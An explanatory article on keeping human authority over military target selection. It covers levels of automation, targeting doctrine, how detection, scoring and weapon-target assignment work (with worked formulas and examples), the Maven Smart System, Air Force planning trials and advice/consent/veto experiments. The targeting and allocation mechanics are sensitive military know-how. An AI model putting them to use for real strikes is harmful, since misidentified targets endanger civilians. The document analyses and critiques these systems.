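# Human Final Authority over Target Selection in Human-AI Teams

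## What it means for a machine to recommend and a person to decide

Human final authority over target selection is an arrangement in which software may propose what a military force should attack, and with which weapons, but a person makes the decision. The software is usually a decision-support system, which turns data into assessments or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Such a system is an advisory AI if it can recommend a target or an allocation of weapons but cannot act on the recommendation without a human decision. Reports that Israel has used such systems in Gaza, and that belligerents have used them in the Russia–Ukraine war, have brought the subject before governments, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Engineers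 have worked on the underlying problem of how to divide a task between an operator and a computer since at least the 1970s.

Much of the recent research is loosely labelled human-AI teaming. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five clusters, and they doubt that findings transfer readily from one cluster to another. One study they describe paired a person with a face-recognition program to admit staff to a building, while another put two people and an AI on an aerial photography mission. Hughes and Habli also borrow a definition of advising from psychology that suits targeting well: professional support from an adviser who has no authority over the person receiving it.

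### One list, four acts

Suppose software gives an officer at a headquarters a list of eight possible targets, drawn from drone video, radio intercepts and older intelligence files. The software ranks a truck parked beside a warehouse first, scoring the truck as a probable rocket launcher. The officer picks the truck, and an artillery battery fires on it.

That sequence contains four acts: finding the candidates, ranking them, choosing one, and carrying out the choice. Here the software found and ranked the candidates, the officer chose one, and a gun crew fired. She made a real choice, but only among the eight candidates on her screen. If the software failed to recognise a second launcher under a camouflage net, that launcher is not on the list, and if it mistook a garage for an ammunition depot, the garage may be third. Blanchard and Bruun likewise say that software used to prioritise targets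 influences which potential targets the user sees and which of them get attention.

They also separate three things that a decision-support system can do. It can describe, by filtering and flagging information; predict events, such as enemy troop movements; and prescribe, by nominating a target or proposing a course of action, which is a detailed plan of which forces do what to which targets, and when. A system may do any of these without the others. The officer's list describes eight objects and, by its order, prescribes one. A machine can therefore perform target nomination, which means proposing a person, object or place as a candidate for attack, well before anyone has decided anything.

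### The ten-level scale and the four-stage model

The standard scale for how much of a task a machine performs comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control remote vehicles and their manipulator arms during search and recovery work, and proposed ten levels of automation. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, used a version of the scale for an experiment with simulated drones. Applied to the officer's list, the levels in that version run like this:

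| Level | What the machine does | What the officer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Raw video and files |
| 2 | Offers the full set of alternatives | Every vehicle in the area |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The eight candidates |
| 4 | Suggests one | The truck, highlighted |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | A completed fire order awaiting her confirmation |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A countdown and a stop button |
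| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A notice that the order has gone |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | A record she can look up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | Possibly nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No part in the matter |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for questions of authority. At level 5, nothing happens to the truck if the officer is on the telephone or unsure, but at level 6 the order is sent anyway. At level 7 the officer can no longer prevent the act, which is tolerable when the machine is labelling a map but not when it is firing a shell.

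A single number still describes the officer's position badly. Her software sits at level 3 or 4 for the choice of target, but nearer level 8 for the search through the video, since it discarded a great many vehicles without telling her and she would learn of them only by asking. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this problem by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action) and giving each stage its own level.

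Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, matched the four stages to military work. Gathering covers monitoring friendly forces and surveillance networks. Analysis covers data fusion, which means filtering raw reports from different sources and combining them into groups a person can read. Decision covers planning, replanning and the rapid allocation of resources, and action covers execution by individuals or teams. The acts in the officer's case do not match these stages one to one. Finding the candidates takes both gathering and analysis. Ranking them involves both analysis and decision, because an order of priority contains a judgement about what is worth attacking, so the software has already made part of the decision.

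This matters for the common design advice, which Rebensky and colleagues pass on, to automate the gathering and analysis of information heavily but keep automation low for decisions and actions where a mistake would be grave. The officer's system follows that advice exactly, yet she still bases her decision on an analysis that she did not make and may be unable to redo. Parasuraman and colleagues warned more generally that automation changes what people do and does not simply take work away from them.

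### Advice, consent, veto and full autonomy

Three modes of working between fully manual and fully automated recur in the research. Rebensky and colleagues built all three into one task, so their interface shows where the modes differ. Four simulated drones photographed soldiers, and a participant had to make sure each soldier was correctly labeled as friendly, enemy or neutral.

In advice mode the machine suggests an answer and the person enters the decision. Participants saw a message giving the drone's suggested label, then chose a label from a menu and confirmed it. In the officer's case, the machine would highlight a truck and leave the fire order blank for the officer to fill in.

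In consent mode, the machine fills in the decision, which takes effect only when the person confirms it. In the experiment, the menu opened with a label already selected, and the participant either confirmed or changed it. The officer would receive a fire order with the target, battery and ammunition already filled in. She has the same authority as in advice mode, since no order takes effect without her in either mode, but she checks an answer instead of composing one. That change alone altered how participants performed in the experiment.

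Under veto mode, the machine's decision takes effect unless the person stops or reverses it. The drones labelled each soldier and filed the sighting as solved, and participants could open the file and correct the label or leave it unreviewed. This is level 7, because the label was in place before anyone reviewed it. A veto over a weapon normally has to work at level 6, where the person has time to stop the launch before it happens, because nobody can undo a launch. Anyone using laboratory findings about "veto" therefore needs to check which of these arrangements the researchers built.

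With full autonomy, the software would pick the truck and send the order without asking for confirmation or giving anyone time to stop it. Rebensky and colleagues left this condition out because they expected people to supervise drones in some form for the foreseeable future.

In policy debates, people more often speak of a "loop". A person is "in the loop" when the action cannot proceed without a human decision, which covers advice and consent. A person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, as in veto mode, and a person "out of the loop" has no part in the individual decision. These terms are convenient but imprecise. Rebensky and colleagues, for example, speak of an agent acting without the human in the loop only from level 8 upwards, so by their usage even an operator who learns of an action afterwards is still in the loop. What happens when the person does nothing is a more reliable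 guide to their role than the label.

### Where recommendations enter the targeting cycle

In an organised military operation the officer's decision is one of many. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), doctrine for operations that combine several services, sets out a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander issues objectives and guidance, including priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and the actions that forces may take against them.
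2. Staffs develop targets, studying enemy systems and their parts to establish what kind of action would produce the effect the commander wants, and put the targets in order of priority.
3. Planners compare the available capabilities with each target.
4. The commander decides, and the subordinate commands assign forces.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the results.

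The phases can overlap, and the results of one round inform the next.

People approve targets at more than one point in this cycle. The land, air and maritime commands nominate targets. Someone must validate them, and someone must approve the prioritised list from which forces work. In the opening guidance, the commander either keeps these powers or delegates them, so "the commander approves" may in practice mean that an officer further down the hierarchy does. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement.

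NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's 2021 targeting doctrine, sets out several steps between suggesting a target and approving it. A new entry starts on a candidate list. Basic development of a target requires its identification, location, function, significance and description. Only after validation can it join the joint target list, or a separate list of restricted targets, and be considered for nomination. Even then, the word "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully attack it. A legal assessment must come before any engagement and cover military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality and precautions, none of which is settled by a machine's high score for a truck.

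Software can make recommendations in nearly every phase of the targeting cycle, though to different degrees. Blanchard and Bruun, who condense the cycle into four phases, regard machine help with overarching goals as more aspiration than fact at present. In target identification, software reportedly already nominates people whose behaviour patterns correlate with those of known suspects, and one American company has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target. During execution, software can track a target or suggest an available weapon. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly alerts operators when a chosen person's phone reaches a given place. After the attack, software can help to estimate the damage. If it wrongly reports that a target survived, that error may lead to a new recommendation.

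The time for review depends on the type of targeting. In deliberate targeting, which handles planned targets, an officer would have days to question a nomination. Dynamic targeting handles targets of opportunity that come up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, and requires a faster response. The officer may have only minutes if the target is a truck about to drive off.

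In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) object to treating these systems as harmless aids. Drawing on reported Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their argument is a legal one based on reported use, and they do not measure how often officers lost control of a decision. But they are right to examine the steps before final approval.

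### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Most legal definitions share this core, though their wording varies. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines.

People also make decisions about autonomous weapons, but they make them earlier and in general terms. They set the types of target, the area and the duration, and the weapon then applies those terms to a particular object that its sensors detect. With decision support, a person decides on the particular target. Blanchard and Bruun describe how this difference affects the way mistakes cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts no one unless somebody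 believes the output and acts on it.

The American Patriot air-defence system shows why the line between a machine recommending and a person deciding is hard to maintain. It has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same launcher and radar can fall on either side of that line, depending on a setting and the orders in force.

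### What authority needs in practice

Decision authority is the recognised power to accept, change or reject a proposed action, and the practical means to do so. Decision-support systems cause harm through the people who use them, so Blanchard and Bruun conclude that reducing the risk depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. Whether the officer can do this depends on four conditions.

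Besides the recommendation, she needs to see the video behind the score and know how old it is and what else stands near the warehouse. More automation can leave her with less of this information. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One showed detailed data with simple filtering, and the other was graphical and used an algorithm to narrow the options. In preliminary results, military users generally found that the detailed display overloaded them, while the graphical one left out too much for them to understand the problem fully.

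To decide, the operator needs enough time to consult a source other than the software and hear back. She needs to know the weapon, the rules of engagement, and how this particular software tends to fail. She also needs the power to refuse, which requires a control that stops the action and commanders who will accept her refusal. If any of these is missing, she can still press "confirm", and the log will record a human decision even though she lacked the means to make one.

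Patriot operators in 2003 had formal authority, but most of the conditions were missing. On 23 March a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado aircraft. Two days later an American F-16 pilot, warned that a hostile radar was targeting him, fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. In automatic mode the operators had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Nearby batteries could make false targets appear on their screens, and Cummings and colleagues judge that 15 seconds was too short to sort these out or to establish by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. After its investigations the US Army acknowledged that it had no standard for Patriot training, that procedures for the automatic mode were unclear, and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. It described its soldiers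 as "100% reliant" on the system. Cummings and colleagues present the link between these incidents and the automatic mode as a belief and do not reconstruct each engagement, so the case cannot show which missing condition was decisive.

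## How the machine arrives at a target list and a plan

The officer who received a list of eight candidates, with a truck at the top, saw the result of several calculations. Software found objects in the drone video, labelled them, compared them with stored records, scored them, discarded everything below a cut-off and ranked the rest. Another calculation can then divide the available weapons among the remaining targets. Somebody had chosen how each step would work, often months earlier and in a different organisation, and the officer works within those choices whether or not she knows about them.

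### Finding the truck and naming it

A frame of drone video is a grid of numbers. A computer-vision model, software trained to pick out objects in images, uses the grid to calculate where an object probably is (detection) and what kind of object it most resembles (classification). Detection puts a box on the screen, and classification adds a label such as "rocket launcher" with a score.

Older military decision aids follow rules that a person can check. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of an aircraft's range, which software calculates from fuel and speed, always producing the same result from the same inputs. Developers train a vision model to recognise a rocket launcher by feeding it images that people have labelled and adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels. The trained model contains no rule for "rocket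 launcher" that a person can check, and even its developers often find it hard to trace how an image led to an answer.

So people settle the labels first. Project Maven, the programme the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, needed as many as 10,000 accurately labelled images to train a single algorithm, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US mapping and imagery agency, took over Maven's image work in 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* puts the number of labels generated so far in the millions and links to news of a planned labelling contract worth more than $700 million. If the labellers never saw a launcher under a tarpaulin, or disagreed about what to call a flatbed carrying pipes, the model will handle such vehicles badly, and the officer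 will see no warning of this on her screen.

The task is also harder than matching faces at airports, because the objects take up much less of the image and someone is often trying to hide them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view, while an object his agency must identify from space fills about 0.02 percent.

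Models that work in one place can fail in another. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks without turrets also caused trouble. The review does not define "success", so these numbers show a steep fall but not how often an officer would see a wrong detection. The book under review also describes a case that favours the machine. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike, and Maven, tested later on the same video, detected him in under a second.

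False alarms matter as much as misses. Long after Maven's arrival in Ukraine, the software still made ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 incorrect detections. If the area held 20 real launchers and the model found every one, about 98 percent of its detections would be wrong. An image alone is rarely enough to act on, so analysts validate the labels and look for other sources.

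### Records, scores and the cut-off

Fusion then adds the radio intercepts, radar tracks and old reports on file. Whitworth said he always looks for several overlapping sources before trusting an identification. The arithmetic supports this practice, but it also shows how fusion can mislead.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 vehicles in the officer's district are launchers. Before anyone looks at the truck, the odds that it is a launcher are 20 to 980, a probability of 2 percent. Its outline on the video is 15 times as common among launchers as among other vehicles, which raises the odds to 300 to 980, or about 23 percent. The files also hold an intercept of a launcher crew's radio near the warehouse. If such intercepts are ten times as common near launchers as elsewhere, the odds rise to 3,000 to 980, which gives the truck a score of about 75 percent. Air-defence software often assesses threats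 this way, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026, *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*).

Here too, people made many of the choices in advance, including which databases to connect, how much weight each source carries and how old a record may be before the software ignores it. If the intercept is two weeks old and the crew has since driven away, it should hardly change the odds, and the estimate for the truck should return to about 23 percent, but the screen still shows 75 percent. The 75 percent estimate is also too high if two reports trace back to one informant and the software counts them separately.

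The officer can catch this only if she can see what went into the score. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) makes that a requirement in a design for Brazil's armed forces. The software would present each threat estimate with the chain of evidence behind it, and no recommendation affecting weapons could take effect without human approval. The paper also proposes measuring what share of recommendations come with a complete chain. This is a sensible test, but the team has not built a prototype, so nobody yet knows how the design would perform on it.

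The next step is to set a threshold, the score below which a candidate drops off the list. The following results for the same 1,000 vehicles are invented but plausible. A strict threshold yields a list of 20 vehicles, of which 12 are launchers, and misses the other eight launchers. A loose threshold yields 108 vehicles, of which 18 are launchers, and misses two. The other 90 vehicles on the loose list are trucks that belong to other people. Better sensors or training can improve both lists, but for any given model, somebody must decide how many wrong candidates to accept for each additional launcher found.

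Setting the confidence threshold is a command decision, though it looks like a software setting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says in a note that the use of Lavender, an Israeli system for searching databases of suspected combatants, reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. A lower-ranking officer may never learn what the threshold is, and may also read too much into the score. A score of 75 percent is a reliable probability only if about three quarters of the vehicles with that score turn out to be launchers, and checking a model on Afghan footage does not establish that this will hold in a jungle.

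Ranking then adds a judgement of importance. Braga and colleagues would have the software prioritise targets by criteria the command has set beforehand, such as how critical a target is, how long the opportunity will last and which forces are free. Suppose the officer's software multiplies the probability that a label is right by the value of the target. The truck, at 75 percent and a value of 10, scores 7.5. An ammunition depot, at 95 percent and a value of 6, scores 5.7. The truck ranks first although its label is much less likely to be right. An officer could easily misread the list by assuming that the first target is the one most likely to be correctly identified.

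### Dividing weapons among targets

Once there is a list, someone must decide which weapon goes to which target. Engineers call this weapon-target assignment: the problem of allocating limited weapons among targets so that the least target value is expected to survive. Pytlak and colleagues write the basic version as

$$\min \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{M} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here *V* is the value of target *j*, and *p* is the probability that weapon *i* destroys it. The variable *x* is 1 if the plan sends weapon *i* to target *j* and 0 otherwise, and each weapon goes to exactly one target. For each target, the planner multiplies the probabilities that each weapon sent there fails, which gives the probability that the target survives. Multiplying this by the target's value and adding the results for all targets gives the expected surviving value. The best plan has the lowest total.

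A small case can be solved by hand. Target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 6. Weapon A succeeds with probability 0.8 against target 1 and 0.7 against target 2. Weapon B succeeds with probability 0.6 against target 1 and 0.3 against target 2. There are four possible plans. The right-hand column shows the result for each if target 1 is worth 20 instead.

| Plan | Surviving value, target 1 worth 10 | Surviving value, target 1 worth 20 |
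|---|---|---|
| A to 1, B to 2 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| A to 2, B to 1 | **5.8** | 9.8 |
| Both to 1 | 6.8 | **7.6** |
| Both to 2 | 11.26 | 21.26 |

With the original values, the best plan sends A to target 2 and B to target 1. Target 1 then survives with probability 0.4 and target 2 with probability 0.3, so the total is 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8. A is the better weapon, but it doesn't go to the more valuable target because B is nearly useless against target 2 and more effective against target 1.

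If target 1 is worth 20, both weapons go there. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the total is 20 × 0.08 + 6 = 7.6, and nobody attacks target 2. In a third case, between these two, target 1 is worth more than 12 but less than 15, and the best plan is to send A to 1 and B to 2. The same sensors, weapons and targets can thus produce three different plans depending on one number that a person typed in, so whoever sets the values shapes the choice before the officer sees it.

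Changing the probabilities can also change the plan. With target 1 worth 10, the recommended plan assumes that A has a 0.7 chance against target 2. If the true chance is below about 0.63, A should go to target 1 instead. The multiplication also assumes that weapons fail independently. Two infrared-guided missiles fired into the same cloud are likely to fail together, so the real chance that target 1 survives both would be higher than 0.08.

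Planners can write further preferences into the problem. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, adds the cost of each weapon and, separately, a minimum probability of hitting particular targets, because some must be hit with near certainty. Either addition can change which plan in the table is best. Suppose target 1 is worth 10 and a shot from B costs 3 on the same scale as target value, while A costs nothing. The best plan is then to send A to target 1 and keep B in reserve, for a total of 8. Now suppose target 1 is worth 20, but the commander insists on at least a 60 percent chance of destroying target 2. Only A can provide that, so the best plan is again A on 2 and B on 1, for a total of 9.8.

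The basic formula has no term for people near a target. This omission does less harm in air defence, for which Pytlak and colleagues wrote their version, because the targets are incoming aircraft and missiles. In an attack on a truck beside a warehouse, possible civilian deaths affect the answer only if somebody removes the target from the list, adds a constraint or adjusts a value. The formula also ignores the chance that a label is wrong. It treats the truck as a launcher worth 10, although the previous step gave a one-in-four chance that it is something else.

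The problem soon becomes too large to solve by hand. With 20 weapons and 20 targets, there are 20 to the power of 20 possible plans, roughly a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Computer scientists class the problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Pytlak and colleagues say that a case with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes to solve in its original form. Recent methods avoid this delay by rewriting the problem. One takes logarithms, which turn the long multiplication into an addition, and approximates the remaining curve with straight lines. Another starts from a small set of "patterns", each a group of weapons aimed at one target, and adds a new pattern only if it would lower the total. These methods can now handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets when all the targets are known in advance. When new targets keep appearing,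 Pytlak and colleagues have the solver plan several stages ahead and replan as the situation changes.

No officer can check the plan by redoing a calculation of that size, but she can ask who set the values, where the hit probabilities came from and what the formula leaves out.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System puts most of these steps on one screen. It is a software platform that displays the vision models' detections alongside other data, and Palantir is its main software integrator. "Maven" alone refers to the wider Pentagon programme, which includes the vision models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on official demonstrations, unpublished company documents and Manson's interviews.

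In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources. Vision models mark possible targets in satellite images or drone video with a yellow box, and analysts review the labels. In the public demonstrations, a user selects one of the detected objects, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by comparing their distance, fuel and time to reach it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

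The platform also includes large language models, which let users query their own documents and build assistants. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role, though in 2026 the Pentagon moved to drop Claude in a dispute over the terms of use. A 2023 Palantir video shows an analyst asking an assistant for battle plans. CSIS treats the video as an illustration of planned features, so it is poor evidence of what soldiers have today.

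According to Palantir representatives cited in *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by the defence-intelligence company Janes, parts of the platform can be automated so that the system connects the sensor to the weapon once a person approves a target. In their example, the software sends the target data straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. Two people still make decisions, but the pilot's decision comes very late and rests on data that someone else has approved.

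The best-known measure of the system's performance comes from exercises held before it came into wide use. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. She and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 and is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history.

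This is a striking saving in labour, but the comparison has limits. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, so readers cannot tell from her report what "performance" covered or how often either cell chose wrongly. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, while the corps practised with simulations and then live fire at practice targets. The count of 20 also leaves out everyone outside the cell, including the people who labelled the system's training images and staff at the companies, at least 21 of them, that helped to build it. Some of the human work is now done earlier and by other employers, where the officer who approves a strike cannot question it.

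Probasco describes experienced soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They knew what the output ought to look like and had the engineers close by, which is harder to arrange as the system spreads. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000 users, and reports that American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans for an eight-hour standard operator course. A course of that length can teach the controls, but it leaves little time to teach operators how a model can fail in conditions such as snow.

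CSIS claims that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. It gives figures for speed and staffing but none for errors, so the part about rigour and judgement remains unproven. Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" for a similar reason, since it assumes that the software strengthens the human role.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has published more about accuracy, though still not much. It ran three trials in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), each testing a different part of the process. According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, DASH-1 dealt with working out which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable, DASH-2 with choosing a weapon for an identified target, and DASH-3 with producing complete courses of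 action.

DASH-2, held in the summer, was therefore close to the assignment problem above. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without machine help, then had two weeks to build tools for them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported the results from Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the trial. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, so the AI was about 400 times as fast per plan.

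But some of the plans would not have worked. Claude described the flaws as subtle. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon but fail to allow for cloud. Such a plan looks complete, and only someone who knows the weapon and has checked the forecast would reject it. In terms of the formula, the tool was using a hit probability for clear skies.

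The official account is more favorable. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) states that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true, since the human plans may also have been flawed, but neither gives the error rates needed to confirm this.

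At the same error rate, a tool that produces more solutions also produces more invalid ones. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, some 300 per problem. If 70 percent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and somebody would have to find them or make sure that nobody used them. The eight seconds include only the time to generate plans. A commander needs to know how long a crew takes to reach a sound decision with the tool, including the time spent checking, and the published results do not include that figure.

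DASH-3 followed in September with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report by Henley, quotes the trial's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that the "best in machine-class" solutions were 97 percent viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes to produce their courses of action, 48 percent of which passed. The tools took less than a minute, and the organisers observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

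The "best" result, 97 percent, came from a single tool. Ohlund said in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the company behind it had cleaned all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The Air Force has not named the company or published the other six teams' scores. The headline therefore compares the top machine result with a general figure for people. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the typical tool with the typical crew, and the gap might then be much smaller.

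The human figure reflects difficult conditions that Ohlund's team set deliberately. Participants worked under stress and outside their normal training, with an hour to solve problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but the people often forgot parts of it under pressure. The trial is therefore good evidence that software helps when a crew faces an unfamiliar problem with too much to read, but much weaker evidence that it helps experienced planners doing their usual work.

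"Viable" is even vaguer. The published accounts do not specify who judged the plans, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The accounts also omit the number of plans, which matters because 48 percent of 25 plans would be much weaker evidence than 48 percent of 2,500. The simulation could not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example in DASH-2, so weather entered the trial only when organisers announced that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. The commander of the host squadron told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus, but Ohlund said in Henley's report that it was not a primary one. A viable plan can also attack the wrong thing, because "viable" describes whether forces could carry out the plan.

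One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. That fits poorly with a pass mark of 97 percent, unless "viable" meant good enough to start from. Ohlund said that no tool in the trial was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

Ohlund has also told SIGNAL Media where he thinks the work is going. With a human "in the loop", he said, the person takes part in creating the decision. With a human "on the loop", the computer makes, sorts, prioritises and sequences all the recommendations, and the person "will then just make some final decisions". Ohlund's version of "on the loop" differs from the usual one because the person still makes the final decision, though the machine does nearly everything that leads up to it.

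Another trial in the series put competing companies' tools into a single government-owned interface and gave crews immediate measurements of each run. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, reports that the arrangement worked and that the crews found the tools helpful, but does not say how many of the plans were sound.

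## Advice, consent, veto and full automation compared

The published Air Force results compare plans made by people with plans made by software. They don't show what happens to the officer's own decisions if her software fills in the fire order for her, or sends it unless she objects. Testing that requires an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only who decides. Researchers have run a few such experiments since 1990, nearly all in simulators. In the most useful ones, they planted machine errors to see whether anyone would catch them.

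### Four drones and 41 supervisors

Rebensky and colleagues had 41 people do the soldier-labelling task four times, once without suggestions and once each in advice, consent and veto mode, in rotating order. Each mission lasted five minutes, and at the end the participant picked a route for a supply convoy, ideally the one free of enemies. In every mission the drones flew past two soldiers without photographing them, and in the three modes with suggestions they also mislabelled two of the 24 they photographed. Detection and labelling were therefore each about 92 percent reliable, and participants knew to expect about 90 percent.

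| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress, as rated by participants | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong routes chosen, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto produced higher accuracy and lower workload and stress than manual work and advice. Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did manual work and advice, so a suggestion alone made little difference. Participants in advice mode still had to open each sighting, study the picture and choose a label, and they rated the mode as less effective than having no suggestions at all. When the system filled in the label for them, they still made the decision, and accuracy rose by four points. Rebensky and colleagues cite an earlier drone study by Ruff,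 Narayanan and Draper (2002) that also found the largest gains with consent.

The most likely reason is time. With 24 sightings in 300 seconds, a participant had 12.5 seconds for each and also had to watch four video feeds for soldiers the drones had missed, so saving a step on every sighting adds up. The gain is still modest, at four percent of about 25 soldiers, or one per mission.

The wording of the message also changed between advice and consent. Participants read what the drone "thinks" the soldier is in advice mode, and how it had "marked" him in consent mode. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that the first wording invited doubt. Participants took the most photographs of their own in advice mode, which the team counted as a sign of distrust, though the overall test for an effect on trust narrowly missed significance. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a pre-filled answer from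 that of more confident wording.

Veto mode is harder to judge by accuracy because the drones had already filed their labels. Someone who never opened a file would still have had 22 soldiers labelled correctly, which is 85 percent of the total if the two missed soldiers are included and 92 percent if they are not. A score of 88.5 percent is close to both figures, so it is weak evidence of how well people supervised.

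The planted errors are more informative. Participants left wrong labels in place more often as the drones did more, and veto mode had the most uncorrected labels. In advice and consent modes, participants found more of the soldiers that the drones had missed than they did in manual mode, but in veto mode they found fewer, even though they had the least labelling to do. Most reported that veto mode helped them to scan and monitor, so their own sense of how well they were supervising was unreliable.

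Rebensky and colleagues prefer consent and say in their discussion that it had the best record on wrong labels, but their results do not quite support that claim. If the number of wrong labels left uncorrected rose with each step up in automation, participants were better at catching them under advice than under consent, and consent's advantage lies in accuracy, workload and stress. The suggestion by Rebensky and colleagues that consent may suit reconnaissance and advice may suit missile strikes fits this pattern, though participants did not fire weapons in the experiment.

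Route choice did not follow map accuracy either. Participants in veto mode had more accurate maps than those in advice mode, yet they chose the wrong route twice, while those in advice mode never did. But participants chose the wrong route in only seven of 164 missions. Even the widest gap, four wrong routes with manual work and none with advice, is weak evidence, because if the two modes were equally good, all four errors would fall in the same mode about one time in eight.

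None of this shows how people would use a veto before the system acts. An officer watching a countdown knows that a gun will fire unless she objects, so she might pay more attention than a student who leaves a wrong label on a map by not objecting, but she might also have far less time.

Participants were 24 years old on average, and more than half had no experience with drones. They had about ten minutes of instruction and a three-minute practice mission. The researchers removed six people as outliers because their trust in the drones, or their habit of taking their own pictures, was far from the average. Removing them makes the statistics cleaner, but a force choosing supervisors needs to know about people who trust the machine far too much or hardly at all.

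### When the computer fires

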